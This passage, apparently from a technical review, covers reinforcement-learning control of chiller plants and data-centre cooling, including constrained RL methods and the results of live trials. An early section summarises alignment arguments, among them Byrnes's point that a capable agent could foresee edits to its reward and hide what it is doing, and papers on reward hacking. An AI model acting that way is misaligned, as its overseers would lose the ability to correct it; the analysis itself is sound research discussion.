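Despite these problems, meter readings have an important advantage over human predictions as rewards, because they measure what an action did. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) observe that language models usually learn from people who judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, so a model can't discover a strategy that its judges undervalue. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the environment that reflect an action's consequences, such as exam results, profit, carbon dioxide levels and energy consumption. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it instead of guessing from the recipe.

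BCOOLER's results give this argument some support. In the conditions that Luo and colleagues compared, the old rules kept the condenser water setpoint fixed. BCOOLER usually chose a colder setpoint, and the whole plant tended to use less power. An engineer scoring each command in advance might have marked down the colder setpoint because the tower fans use more power to reach it.

Silver and Sutton recognize that maximizing one fixed signal would not give users what they want. They propose a reward function, perhaps a neural network, that adapts to each user. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The agent would learn from that reward, and the user's reports of satisfaction would gradually change how the network combines the signals. They call this bi-level optimization, with user feedback at the top level and measurements at the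 lower one. It could allow people to correct a bad reward before it does much damage. In the old thought experiment about a machine that turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips, they say, signs of human concern would change the reward long before the resources were used up. They compare this to people revising the goals they set for each other, and acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

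The main objection is that a measurement taken from the real world is still only a proxy for the goal. PUE is calculated entirely from real meter readings, yet it can favour a data hall that wastes more electricity. Measuring consequences removes the need to guess them, but someone still has to choose what to measure.

The adaptive reward could fix the PUE example if the operator noticed the higher bill and complained, since the network could then shift weight from PUE to total energy. But the operator might not notice, because total power rose by less than 3%, which a busy month of computing could easily hide, and the dashboard would show a better PUE. User feedback is also a proxy, since it measures what the user has noticed.

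In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an April 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes argues that the difficulty gets worse as agents become more capable. A clever method for choosing among reward signals doesn't help, he argues, if every available combination would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. He accepts that the usual remedy, watching for bad behaviour and editing the reward, works today and will continue to work for some time. But he says it fails once an agent can foresee the edit and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. Rewards that cover only a short period might reduce the danger, but he thinks they would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

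BCOOLER's 15-minute window already involved that sacrifice, and its cooling commands gave it no way to resist an engineer who changed its reward. Silver and Sutton's answer is mostly adequate for controllers like this, provided that someone measures enough to notice the problem. Byrnes's objection concerns much more general agents, which Silver and Sutton's proposal also covers.

Two theoretical papers explain how a small error in a reward can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give some credit for reaching an intermediate stage as well as for reaching the goal. In its main example, a policy can earn a twentieth of the goal's reward at every time step by staying at the intermediate stage. Under the paper's assumptions, the policy with the highest average score stays there and never reaches the goal. The user's fitness reward has the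 same weakness, because steps and sleep are means to fitness. So does PUE, because a small cooling share is useful only as a way to use less electricity.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known reward hacking has been benign and that designers could usually correct the objective. They study an objective that stays unchanged and scores only outcomes, as grounded rewards do. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing such an objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour remains safe. In their example of an AI agent that maintains software for an electricity grid, random actions would rarely even produce a code change that the utility accepted. Preventing catastrophe through the objective alone would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also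 prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

These results assume that expertly pursuing an arbitrary objective is much worse than acting without any knowledge. That is plausible for an agent with many ways to affect the world, but much less so for a program that controls 12 cooling commands, where the low-level loops and safety checks limit the worst outcome. Silver and Sutton could also reply that their reward isn't fixed, but they say in a footnote that grounded human feedback can be viewed as a single reward forming the agent's overall objective. On that view, the measurements can change while the top-level goal of satisfying the user stays fixed, so the argument by Marklund and colleagues may still apply.

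*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an undated reply on a personal website, accepts that agents need to learn from what actually happened, but argues that Silver and Sutton give too little attention to learning from other people through language. BCOOLER's development supports both sides. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list every rule in advance, which favours correcting a controller after seeing what it does, as Silver and Sutton propose. But instead of using a satisfaction score, engineers discussed the controller's decisions with the building equipment company and the managers, worked out which constraints were wrong, and rewrote them.

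## Limits on actions and on future readings

BCOOLER's reward counted only electricity, so a policy that left the building too warm could have scored well. Luo and colleagues guarded against this with constraints, limits a controller must respect even when breaking them would raise its reward.

### The constrained problem

BCOOLER's task was to find the policy that maximizes the expected return (the average over everything that chance affects, such as the weather) while meeting two kinds of limit at every step *t*:

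x ≤ a_t ≤ y

c(readings over the next 15 minutes) ≤ u

The limit on *a* is an action constraint. It applies to the command, such as a chiller setpoint that must stay between 40 and 52 °F, so software can check it before sending the command. The limit on *c* is an observation constraint, which applies to what a sensor reads after the command takes effect. In BCOOLER, *c* picks out the highest or lowest reading of one sensor. A typical constraint is that the water in the common pipe must not exceed 45 °F at any time in the next 15 minutes. The water temperature depends partly on the weather and the occupants, so the controller can only predict whether it will stay within the limit.

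Most research uses a looser formulation, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds one or more costs to the reward and limits the expected total of each cost. Suppose the cost in each five-minute step is the number of degrees by which the pipe exceeds 45 °F, and the limit is an expected total of 12 per day. A policy could meet this limit by running 1 °F over for an hour each day, or 12 °F over for five minutes. It could also keep the pipe at or below 45 °F for nine days and have a cost of 120 on the tenth, because the limit applies only to the average.

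Some stricter versions limit the probability of leaving a safe set of states. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is not equivalent to limiting an expected total. Another version, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), requires the total cost to stay within budget with probability 1. Designers can also require every step to respect the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this as much harder and says that designers often enforce it with a filter outside the learner. BCOOLER's observation constraints are closest to this per-step version, although small violations were acceptable.

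When a constraint limits an average, the best policy may have to act at random, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows with a two-state example. Suppose a plant has a frugal mode that draws 500 kW but runs 2 °F over the temperature limit, and a careful mode that draws 600 kW and stays within it. The constraint allows an average of 1 °F over. A policy that always uses the same mode has to use the careful one, but a policy that picks either mode with equal probability every hour meets the constraint with an average of 550 kW. The same article notes that random decisions are hard to justify where people expect accountability, which probably includes building management.

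### Four ways to enforce a limit

| Method | What it changes | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The reward, by subtracting a fixed price for violations | The price |
| Lagrange multiplier | The reward, with a price that rises and falls during training | The limit, and how fast the price moves |
| Filter | The list of possible actions, by removing unsafe ones before the choice | A way to tell which actions are unsafe |
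| Correction | The chosen action, by exchanging it for a safe one | A way to tell which actions are unsafe, and a rule for the exchange |

A penalty is the easiest to add because the learning program stays the same, but its size is hard to choose. In the two-mode plant, the frugal mode scores better with any penalty below 50 kW per degree, and the careful mode with any penalty above that. At exactly 50 the modes tie, and the coin toss scores the same as running the frugal mode all day, so no penalty reliably produces the best policy.

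In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example of the same failure in which the best answer involves no randomness. The task is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, but adding a fixed multiple of sin x to the objective never leads there. If the multiple is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If it is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. This criticism doesn't apply to penalties on only the excess over a limit. But according to *CSPO* (2026), those penalties often need large coefficients that vary from problem to problem, and can make the policy too cautious.

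Even when a good penalty coefficient exists, finding it can take several attempts. Ramirez and colleagues describe a case in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be set to zero, and finding a suitable coefficient took seven complete training runs. On a real chiller plant, each attempt could take weeks. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to obtain penalties for violations at all. A manager may be sure that the pipe should stay below 45 °F without knowing how many kilowatt-hours to trade for an extra degree.

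A learner also has to break a limit before it can learn from a penalty. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, counted such violations in a simulated data centre with a 32 °C limit. Training lasted 50 simulated days with a decision every 15 minutes, or 4,800 decisions. In the worst cases the penalized learner broke the limit more than 1,000 times, sometimes by over 15 °C. The penalty had a small fixed weight. A heavier one might have led to fewer violations, but the learner would still have needed some to learn from.

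A Lagrange multiplier, λ, replaces the fixed price with one that the program adjusts as it learns:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))

C is the cost under the current policy, *d* is the budget, and η sets how fast the multiplier changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". Suppose the two-mode plant starts with a multiplier of 35, and η is 10. The controller chooses the frugal mode, which runs 1 °F over budget, so the multiplier rises to 45 and then to 55. The controller now chooses the careful mode, and the multiplier falls back to 45. The plant then keeps alternating between the two modes. It meets the average limit exactly but is too warm half the time, so this method doesn't work if every reading has to stay within the limit.

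This kind of oscillation is a known weakness of the method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it gets worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. As a remedy, Ramirez and colleagues updated the multiplier with a proportional-integral controller, similar to the equipment loops in a chiller plant. With enough damping, it found the correct solution to the cosine problem at every limit they tried.

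### A contrast from video compression

*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem with multipliers. Its program, MuZero-RC, decides how heavily to compress each frame of a video. The goal is the best picture quality with a bitrate (data per second) no higher than a target. This takes planning, because a video that begins with a person talking and ends with a sports highlight needs most of its data at the end.

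The right penalty for exceeding the target depends on the video, because busy scenes are harder to keep within the target than still ones. The method would therefore need a separate penalty multiplier for every combination of video and target. When Mandhane and colleagues trained a version with a multiplier, it exceeded the target in 26% of test cases, nearly always by more than 5%. It landed within 5% of the target in fewer than 1% of cases, and it needed 256% more data than libvpx, the standard software, for the same quality.

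A method called self-competition replaced the multiplier. For each video and target, the program keeps a running average of its own past quality and of how far it exceeded the target. A new attempt earns +1 if it beats that record and −1 if it doesn't. If either the new attempt or the record exceeds the target, the comparison uses only the excess; otherwise it uses quality. The size limit therefore takes priority, and nobody has to decide how much added quality would justify an extra kilobit.

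On 3,062 five-second clips, MuZero-RC exceeded the target in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for libvpx, and exceeded it by more than 5% in 2% of cases, compared with 6%. It also used 4.7% less data for the same quality, and a variant used 6.3% less. Small excesses are acceptable in video, but breaking a safety limit this often would be a poor result. The method also depends on compressing the same video several times during training, and a chiller plant can't repeat a day under identical conditions.

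### Filtering and correcting actions

Filters and corrections act on the commands and leave the reward unchanged. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call filtering "action masking" and divide corrections into two types. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, while replacement substitutes another safe action, perhaps from a backup controller. Filtering suits a program that compares a list of candidate actions. A neural network that outputs a single action has no list to filter, so correction suits it.

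Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, developed a projection method with data centre cooling as one of its intended uses. It predicts the next reading with a simple formula:

next reading ≈ current reading + g × action

A neural network supplies the sensitivity *g* for the current state. Suppose the pipe is at 44 °F, the limit is 45 °F, and each degree added to the chiller setpoint raises the next reading by 0.8 °F (*g* = 0.8). If the policy proposes adding 2 °F, the predicted reading is 45.6 °F. The smallest correction that meets the limit reduces the increase to 1.25 °F, which brings the prediction to 45 °F.

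Dalal and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated tasks, steering a ball or a spaceship away from walls, and recorded no violations in any of ten training runs per task. They also tried penalties that began at six different distances from the walls, and all left many violations. These tasks were much easier than running a chiller plant, because the method assumed that only one limit would matter at a time. In the same tests, logs in which the action stayed constant throughout each run produced more accurate predictions but worse protection than logs with varied actions.

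Wang and colleagues argue that the straight-line formula is too crude for a data hall, where the temperature rise depends on the heat from the servers divided by the airflow. They used a physical model instead, and changed each unsafe command by the smallest amount needed to make it safe according to the model. In simulation, this method and initial training on records from a conventional controller together cut violations by 94.5% to 99% compared with using a penalty. The physical model could be fitted to records of safe operation alone, whereas a neural network in their tests needed examples of unsafe conditions, which operators want to avoid producing.

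### How BCOOLER chooses an action

BCOOLER filters its actions. Every five minutes it has to turn fresh sensor readings into a set of commands within one minute.

Hand-written rules first decide how many chillers to run. The managers did not want a chiller to switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to tell whether one fewer chiller would be enough. Luo and colleagues excluded the order in which the chillers take turns from the experiment because its effects last for weeks.

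The software then builds a list of candidates, each with a value for each of the 12 commands. Most candidates are close to the previous commands, to allow fine adjustment, and a few are further away. Just four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations, so the software adds one command at a time and immediately discards partial combinations that break any of the 59 action constraints. If more than 100,000 candidates remain, it keeps a random selection of about that many.

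Ten neural networks evaluate each candidate. They have the same design but start from different random weights and see the training data in a different order. Each takes the 50 sensor readings and 12 commands as inputs and makes 25 predictions: one for average power over the next 15 minutes and one for each of the 24 observation constraints. The software calculates the mean of the ten predictions and their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree. For an upper limit, a candidate passes only if

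mean + standard deviation ≤ limit

BCOOLER also adds the standard deviation to each candidate's predicted power, and it normally chooses the passing candidate with the lowest total. The table shows four candidates with invented numbers and an upper limit of 45 °F on the water temperature in the common pipe.

| Candidate | Highest pipe temperature (°F) | With margin | Power (kW) | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
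| A: chillers at 43 °F | 43.6 ± 0.3 | 43.9 | 612 ± 4 | 616 |
| B: chillers at 44 °F | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 44.7 | 598 ± 5 | 603 |
| C: like B, with unusually low condenser flow | 44.3 ± 0.5 | 44.8 | 592 ± 15 | 607 |
| D: chillers at 44.5 °F | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 45.3 | 590 ± 6 | 596 |

The filter removes D because its predicted temperature, though below the limit, exceeds it once the margin is added. Of the other three actions, C has the lowest predicted power, but the networks' predictions for C differ so much that the controller chooses B.

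BCOOLER explores in 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day. In those steps, it subtracts the uncertainty in the power prediction instead of adding it, so C's score becomes 577 kW and B's 593 kW. It then picks an action at random, with a higher probability for better scores, which makes C the most likely choice. If C is efficient, the next day's training data will include evidence of it. D stays excluded because exploratory actions have to pass the same filter.

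A more common design trains a policy network to output the commands directly. Luo and colleagues decided against it partly because it is hard to build a network whose output satisfies so many interacting limits, and they would have had to tune the trade-offs between those limits. Searching a list is slower, but an engineer can change a limit without retraining, provided the networks already predict the reading it applies to.

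### What the filter guarantees

BCOOLER can guarantee that its actions satisfy their constraints. If the configuration says that a setpoint may not exceed 52 °F, BCOOLER excludes every higher setpoint from its list of candidate actions. It cannot guarantee that a chiller will reach the setpoint it receives, since a chiller at full capacity may fail to do so.

For observation constraints, the guarantee holds only if the predictions are correct, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The margin of one standard deviation helps, but it is thin. If prediction errors followed a bell curve and the networks' disagreement measured them accurately, a candidate at the edge of the filter would still break the limit about 16% of the time. Such candidates are attractive because saving energy often means running close to a limit.

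The networks can also agree and be wrong. All ten learn from the same records, so a condition missing from those records can cause the same error in all of them. If they all underestimated B's temperature by 1 °F, the water would reach 45.3 °F even though B had passed the filter. Searching many candidates makes this worse. If half of 100,000 candidates are unsafe and the filter wrongly passes one in a thousand of those, 50 unsafe candidates remain. These may be among the candidates that use the least energy, because warmer water saves energy even when the networks underestimate its temperature.

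For a hard guarantee of safety, Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover every error and disturbance that could affect safety, and each permitted action to lead only to states where another safe action is available. BCOOLER's filter meets neither condition. It checks the next 15 minutes but not whether any candidate will pass after that, so it could approve a sequence of commands that leaves no acceptable option. BCOOLER's main protections against this were the building management system's own checks and the option of returning to the old rules.

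These weaknesses are easier to accept in a cooling plant than in a self-driving car. A mistake that leaves the water slightly warm for 15 minutes is a nuisance, and measurements of it become part of the next day's training data.

### The two live trials

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER at two sites for about three months each. One was a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and the other cooled a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER and the old rule-based controller alternated daily, so both faced similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every weekday once a fortnight.

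The analysis left out the two hours after each handover to reduce the effect of one controller's decisions on the other's results. It sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each band. If the load was calculated from the water's flow and temperature change, as is usual, this method also limits the credit a controller gets for saving energy by delivering less cooling, because those hours would fall into a lower load band.

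BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with the previous year, because each controller ran the same equipment in the same season. Two hours may not be enough to remove all of the carryover, though, because if one controller left a large building warm at midnight, the other might still be removing that heat the next morning.

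Before the trials, engineers had retuned the old rules while preparing the sites for AI control. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more compared with the rules in an average plant. That is probably true, but an owner could get some of the extra saving by retuning the rules, without RL.

Savings over a whole year could differ from those in the trials, which both took place between the hot and cool seasons. BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load. When machines run near full capacity, there is less room to choose how to run them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it saves 15% in mild hours and 4% in hot ones. The same controller's savings would be 10.6% in a trial with 60% mild hours and 8.4% in one with 40%. Luo and colleagues list a better model, software fixes and autumn weather as possible causes of the rise in savings during the trial, but they can't separate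 their effects.

They also couldn't run ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system to measure its contribution, because there wasn't time to run each version long enough to meet a range of conditions. The savings are therefore those of the whole system, including the hand-written rules for the chillers. Nobody knows how many violations the uncertainty margin prevented, or how much extra energy it required.

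In one trial, BCOOLER satisfied its observation constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the old rules. This is reassuring, because BCOOLER could have saved energy by breaking the limits more often. But the managers wrote these constraints specially for BCOOLER, while the old rules came from an earlier design, so matching the old rules' rate does not show that the filter was especially effective. The claim that occupants stayed equally comfortable also depends on the managers having chosen the right constraints.

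### Errors in the constraints

The managers had never needed to write their limits as inequalities. Some limits were simple numbers, but others changed with conditions. One let a temperature vary linearly with another measurement, with a 3-degree allowance and an overall cap, and the manager could change the values it used. Formulas like this help explain why the managers struggled to list every limit in advance.

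Some constraints conflicted. As an invented example, suppose one constraint keeps the chiller setpoint at or below 44 °F and another limits changes to 1 °F per step. If the setpoint is 46 °F when BCOOLER takes over from the old rules, the second constraint allows only 45 to 47 °F, so no setpoint satisfies both, even though each constraint is sensible on its own. In the real plant, Luo and colleagues found such conflicts when BCOOLER produced no action and control went back to the old rules.

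Other constraints were too tight. This is harder to notice because the controller keeps running but saves less energy. The team found these constraints by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers violated them. The team and Trane relaxed or corrected these limits.

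This way of finding mistakes mainly catches limits that are too tight, which eventually produce an empty list of actions, a puzzling difference from the old rules, or a violation by both controllers. It doesn't reveal a limit that nobody wrote down. The filter passes the action, the energy meter records a saving, and the omission comes to light only if a person notices the result and objects. The old rules are also an imperfect standard for relaxing a limit, because an action that was harmless when they triggered it occasionally might cause harm if an optimizer took it every time it saved energy.

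## Learning from a few hours on the plant, from logs, or from a simulator

BCOOLER learned while running real plants, where a mistake usually meant slightly warm water for 15 minutes. A mistake in a data centre can be more serious, because overheated servers may shut down and interrupt whatever is running on them. Engineers have tried to avoid such mistakes by letting the controller experiment briefly within tight limits, training it only on logs of past operation, or training it in a simulator.

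Much of this work concerns the air in the server rooms rather than the chiller plant. Servers draw air from a cold aisle and blow it out into a hot aisle. Air-cooling units take in the hot air, blow it across coils carrying chilled water and return it to the cold aisles. Each unit has an adjustable fan and water valve. Each usually has its own PID loop, so one unit can run at full capacity while the one next to it does very little.

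### Three hours of random changes

Google tried brief experiments on a large server floor with several dozen air-cooling units, which Lazic, Lu and colleagues describe in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018). For three hours, software moved every fan and valve at random. Every 30 seconds, it calculated

new setting = old setting + a random step between −Δ and Δ

and cut off any result outside a permitted range. The range came from past operation, and the limit Δ protected the hardware from sudden changes. As an invented example, if fans may run at 40 to 80% and Δ is 2 points, a fan at 60% moves to somewhere between 58% and 62%.

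The software then fitted a linear model, which predicts each temperature and pressure as a weighted sum of recent readings and settings. Three hours of data include only 360 readings per sensor, so the engineers built the floor layout into the model. In the model, each cold-aisle temperature depends on at most the six nearest units, and places with the same arrangement of equipment share weights, so data from one row improve the predictions for the others.

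The controller used this model to plan by MPC, updating its plan every 30 seconds. It minimized the sum of the squared distances of temperatures and pressures from their targets and the squared effort of the fans and valves. Lazic and colleagues call the whole method model-based RL.

The only hard limits were on the fans and valves. Nothing in the method forbade a high temperature, as Wang and colleagues also point out. Its safety therefore depended on the assumption that no combination of permitted settings could overheat the servers before someone intervened. That is plausible for three hours of small changes, since dozens of fans moving independently are unlikely to slow down together. It is less certain when a planner coordinates all the fans, or in conditions that didn't occur during those three hours. Lazic and colleagues note that a long-running system might need to explore again as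 conditions change.

They also tested whether the random changes were necessary by running the planner for about a day with each of three models. When temperatures and pressures were close to their targets, the average cost was 110 with the model trained on the three hours of random changes. It was 118 with a model trained on a week of logs from the PID loops, which is 56 times as much data, and 140 with a model trained on three hours in which the controller always chose what looked best so far.

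The PID loops kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it, so a model can fit their logs by learning that difference without learning what the valve does. A planner using that model might then close the valve to save water and expect the air to stay cool. In practice, the controller that used a model trained on the logs held temperatures and pressures less accurately but was still usable. Over all the data, including times when it missed its targets, its cost was less than 1% higher than that of the controller whose model was trained on random changes.

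The team compared one day of control by the planner with a baseline week of control by the PID loops, using the same type of temperature target. The table shows the average cost under different conditions.

| Water entering the units | Server load | PID loops | Learned controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
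| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |

The learned controller did best when cooling was hard and did worse than the PID loops when it was easy. Overall, it reduced the quantity its planner minimizes by 17.9% and the dollar cost by 6%. A version that controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly saved about 9%, partly by running closer to the temperature and pressure limits. Both savings figures cover only the server floor, and Lazic and colleagues say longer experiments would be needed to measure the savings precisely.

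This paper mentions DeepMind's earlier work only as a demonstration that machine learning can improve PUE. It contains no critique of Google's 40% claim, although Jadhav and Liu cite it as one.

### Learning only from logs

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reject both live experiments and simulators as ways to train a controller. They consider training on a working data centre nearly impossible, although Google had done it for three hours. They also argue that accurate simulators cost too much to build and still differ too much from the real room.

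Their system controlled two rooms of a large commercial data centre in China, which hosts servers for a video-sharing website. One room has 11 air-cooling units and the other has 10. The logs covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, with a reading every five minutes, or about 320,000 in total. That is little data for choosing more than 20 settings at once, especially since the PID loops had kept the settings within a narrow range.

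The reward subtracts four kinds of cost from a constant. Two are the cube of each fan's speed, which approximates its power, and the opening of each water valve. The others penalize high temperatures in the cold aisles and in the air leaving the units. For a temperature *T* and a limit of 25 °C, the penalty before weighting is

ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

This penalty is 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 3.05 at 28 °C. It therefore discourages high temperatures before they reach the limit but doesn't forbid them.

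Zhan and colleagues built two kinds of prior knowledge into the learner. The first is the layout of the room, which they encoded in a graph neural network that links each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units. The model therefore doesn't have to learn from limited data which units affect which sensors.

The second is time-reversal symmetry. The basic laws of mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards, so a film of a frictionless pendulum looks just as plausible in reverse. The learner has a forward model *f*, which predicts how the room will change over the next step, and a reverse model *g*, which starts from the later state and predicts the change back. Training pushes them to cancel:

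f(state, action) + g(state + f(state, action), action) ≈ 0

Suppose the forward model predicts that the hot aisle will warm from 30.0 to 30.4 °C. Starting from 30.4 °C, the reverse model should predict a change of −0.4 °C. If it predicts −0.9 °C, at least one of them is wrong. (The real models compare compressed descriptions of the room, not single temperatures.)

The symmetry can apply to a real room, even though heat flows from hot to cold and doesn't flow back by itself. The equation only requires the two models to agree about a short step, which is possible for any smoothly changing system, including one that loses heat.

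The same check restrains the policy when it proposes settings missing from the logs. Training rewards the policy for a high estimated return and penalizes it for departing from the logged action and for any disagreement between the two models. An unfamiliar setting is therefore penalized less if the models agree about its effects. In six-hour tests on a small rig, a policy trained without the symmetry saved less energy at both low and high server loads. However, both models learn from the same logs, so they can agree and both be wrong, as can BCOOLER's ten networks.

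### What the savings and the clean safety record depend on

The policy ran in the two rooms for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. The owner first let it control four units per room, then six, then all of them. The table shows the electricity used by all of a room's air-cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by its servers.

| Controller | Dates | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID loops | 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
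| Policy, 4 units | 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Policy, 6 units | 23–29 September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Policy, all units | A: 11–12 November; B: 30 October–1 November | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Zhan and colleagues report these results as savings of 14 to 21%, calculated from a ratio. The cooling units' own power fell from about 25 to 20 kW in one room and from 37 to 30 kW in the other, so the improvement didn't come from a growing denominator, as it can with PUE.

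The baseline, 14 hours of PID control over two days in May, is a bigger problem. The four-unit tests followed immediately, so their savings of 14 to 18% are fairly convincing, but the 20 and 21% figures compare late autumn with May. Zhan and colleagues matched the periods by server load, but colder chilled water could also have reduced the fans' work. They partly address this with before-and-after tests in the autumn, in which the water temperature stayed steady while the cooling units' share of electricity fell. They also ran the policy for 14 days and then the PID loops for 14 days, and the policy did better at every server load. Alternating the controllers daily, as BCOOLER did, would have dealt with seasonal changes more reliably.

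The PID loops may also have been a weak baseline. Several kept their fans at almost constant speed for long periods, even when the server load changed sharply. The policy generally ran the fans slower and opened the valves slightly more. In Room A, controlling only four of the 11 units cut the whole room's cooling-unit power by almost a fifth. If all 11 had drawn equal power before, those four must have halved theirs, which takes only a 21% reduction in fan speed. A good engineer might have achieved some of that saving by retuning the loops, but the trials in the working data centre didn't include a retuned baseline.

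The saving also covers only the air-cooling units, although the paper describes it as a saving in the data centre's cooling system. It is about 12 kW, or about 1% of the nearly 1,200 kW used by the servers in the two rooms. Opening the valves further could have moved some of the work to the chilled water pumps. Zhan and colleagues found no significant change in pump speed, but they don't report the electricity used by the pumps or chillers.

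They observed no violations of the safety or operating limits. The main limit was 25 °C in the cold aisles, which they describe as standard industry practice. The policy kept the aisles well below this limit, and the PID loops also kept them below it in the 14-day comparison. The policy was therefore safe in ordinary conditions, but there is little evidence of what it would do close to the limit. For much of the testing, PID loops still controlled other units, which could have compensated for the policy's mistakes. The two runs in the table in which the policy controlled all units lasted about 79 hours in total.

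Even 2,000 hours is a short time to watch for a rare event. If violations occurred at random and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one violation every four weeks.

A harder test used a small rig with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a temperature limit of 22 °C. The policy stayed within the limit in six-hour runs at three server loads. Two other learned controllers managed temperature poorly. One of them was trained by a standard offline method designed to be conservative about unfamiliar actions, so that kind of conservatism doesn't guarantee a cool room. Making the temperature penalty ten times heavier changed the policy's energy use by only 3 to 4%, up at one load and down at another. Zhan and colleagues see this as robustness, but it could also mean that the limit had little influence on the policy.

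Their software also averaged each command with the previous four. This prevents sudden changes in the equipment but slows the response to an emergency. If the policy switches to full fan speed, the unit makes a fifth of the change immediately and completes it 20 minutes later. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one commercial site and that penalties in the reward may not ensure safety in unusual conditions.

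### Training in a simulator

A controller trained in a simulator can make mistakes without damaging anything. Meta trained its controller this way because it considered online learning too risky for the servers. Its data centres cool their servers with outdoor air, adding water when the air is too hot or dry. The air supplied to the servers must be between 65 and 85 °F, with a relative humidity of 13 to 80%. The RL controller sets only how much air the supply fans deliver, and ordinary control loops still regulate temperature and humidity.

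The simulator uses a building's geometry, materials and equipment to calculate how the building responds to weather, server load and control settings. Each training run starts from a state recorded in a real data centre. The learner tries different airflows, the simulator predicts the next state and the reward, and the best pairs of state and airflow become training data for the policy. This keeps the starting points realistic while letting the learner try actions missing from the logs. Engineers can also simulate extreme weather, or a new building with no logs yet.

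Meta reports that its policy cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in a live pilot in one region. Temperatures stayed within specification, and by 2024 Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres. But Meta doesn't explain how it calculated the savings. One graph compares the policy's airflow with the old control system's setpoint, and Meta notes that airflow savings are easy to convert into energy savings. This suggests that the 20% may have been calculated from airflow rather than metered. Fan power grows with the cube of airflow, so about 7% less airflow would be enough to save 20% of the energy. Meta gives no margin of error and no measure of how well the simulator predicted the real building.

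In contrast, all the results from Wang and colleagues are simulated. Their learner reached a stable level of performance in about 50 simulated days when it was first trained on a conventional controller's logs, compared with about 400 days to reach a similar level without that training.

The physical model that corrects the learner's unsafe commands is a heat balance. In its simplest form,

hall temperature = supply air temperature + server heat / (constant × airflow)

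With 100 kW of heat and 10 kg of air per second, the air warms by about 10 °C. At half the airflow, it warms by about 20 °C. A linear model fitted between 10 and 9 kg per second would predict only about 16 °C, so a safety check that relied on it could approve a dangerous command.

Wang and colleagues ran one test with load logs from 4,000 real servers, but the cooling was still simulated. A learner restrained only by a penalty broke the temperature limit 3,446 times. With the physical correction, there were 42 violations. When the correction also assumed that server load would rise as steeply as it ever had in the logs, the number fell to 18. This last version used 3.4% more power than the learner with the penalty and 25.7% less than the conventional controller.

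That saving is far larger than the roughly 1% of server electricity that Zhan and colleagues saved in real rooms. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the simulated controller affected the chillers and the servers' fans as well as the air-cooling units. In an earlier simulation, most settings of the learned controller cut the servers' power by more than 20%, because cooler supply air let their fans slow down. The result therefore depends heavily on how the simulator models those fans. The baseline controller was also simple and adjusted only the supply air to hold the hall at a target temperature.

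### The gap between simulator and plant

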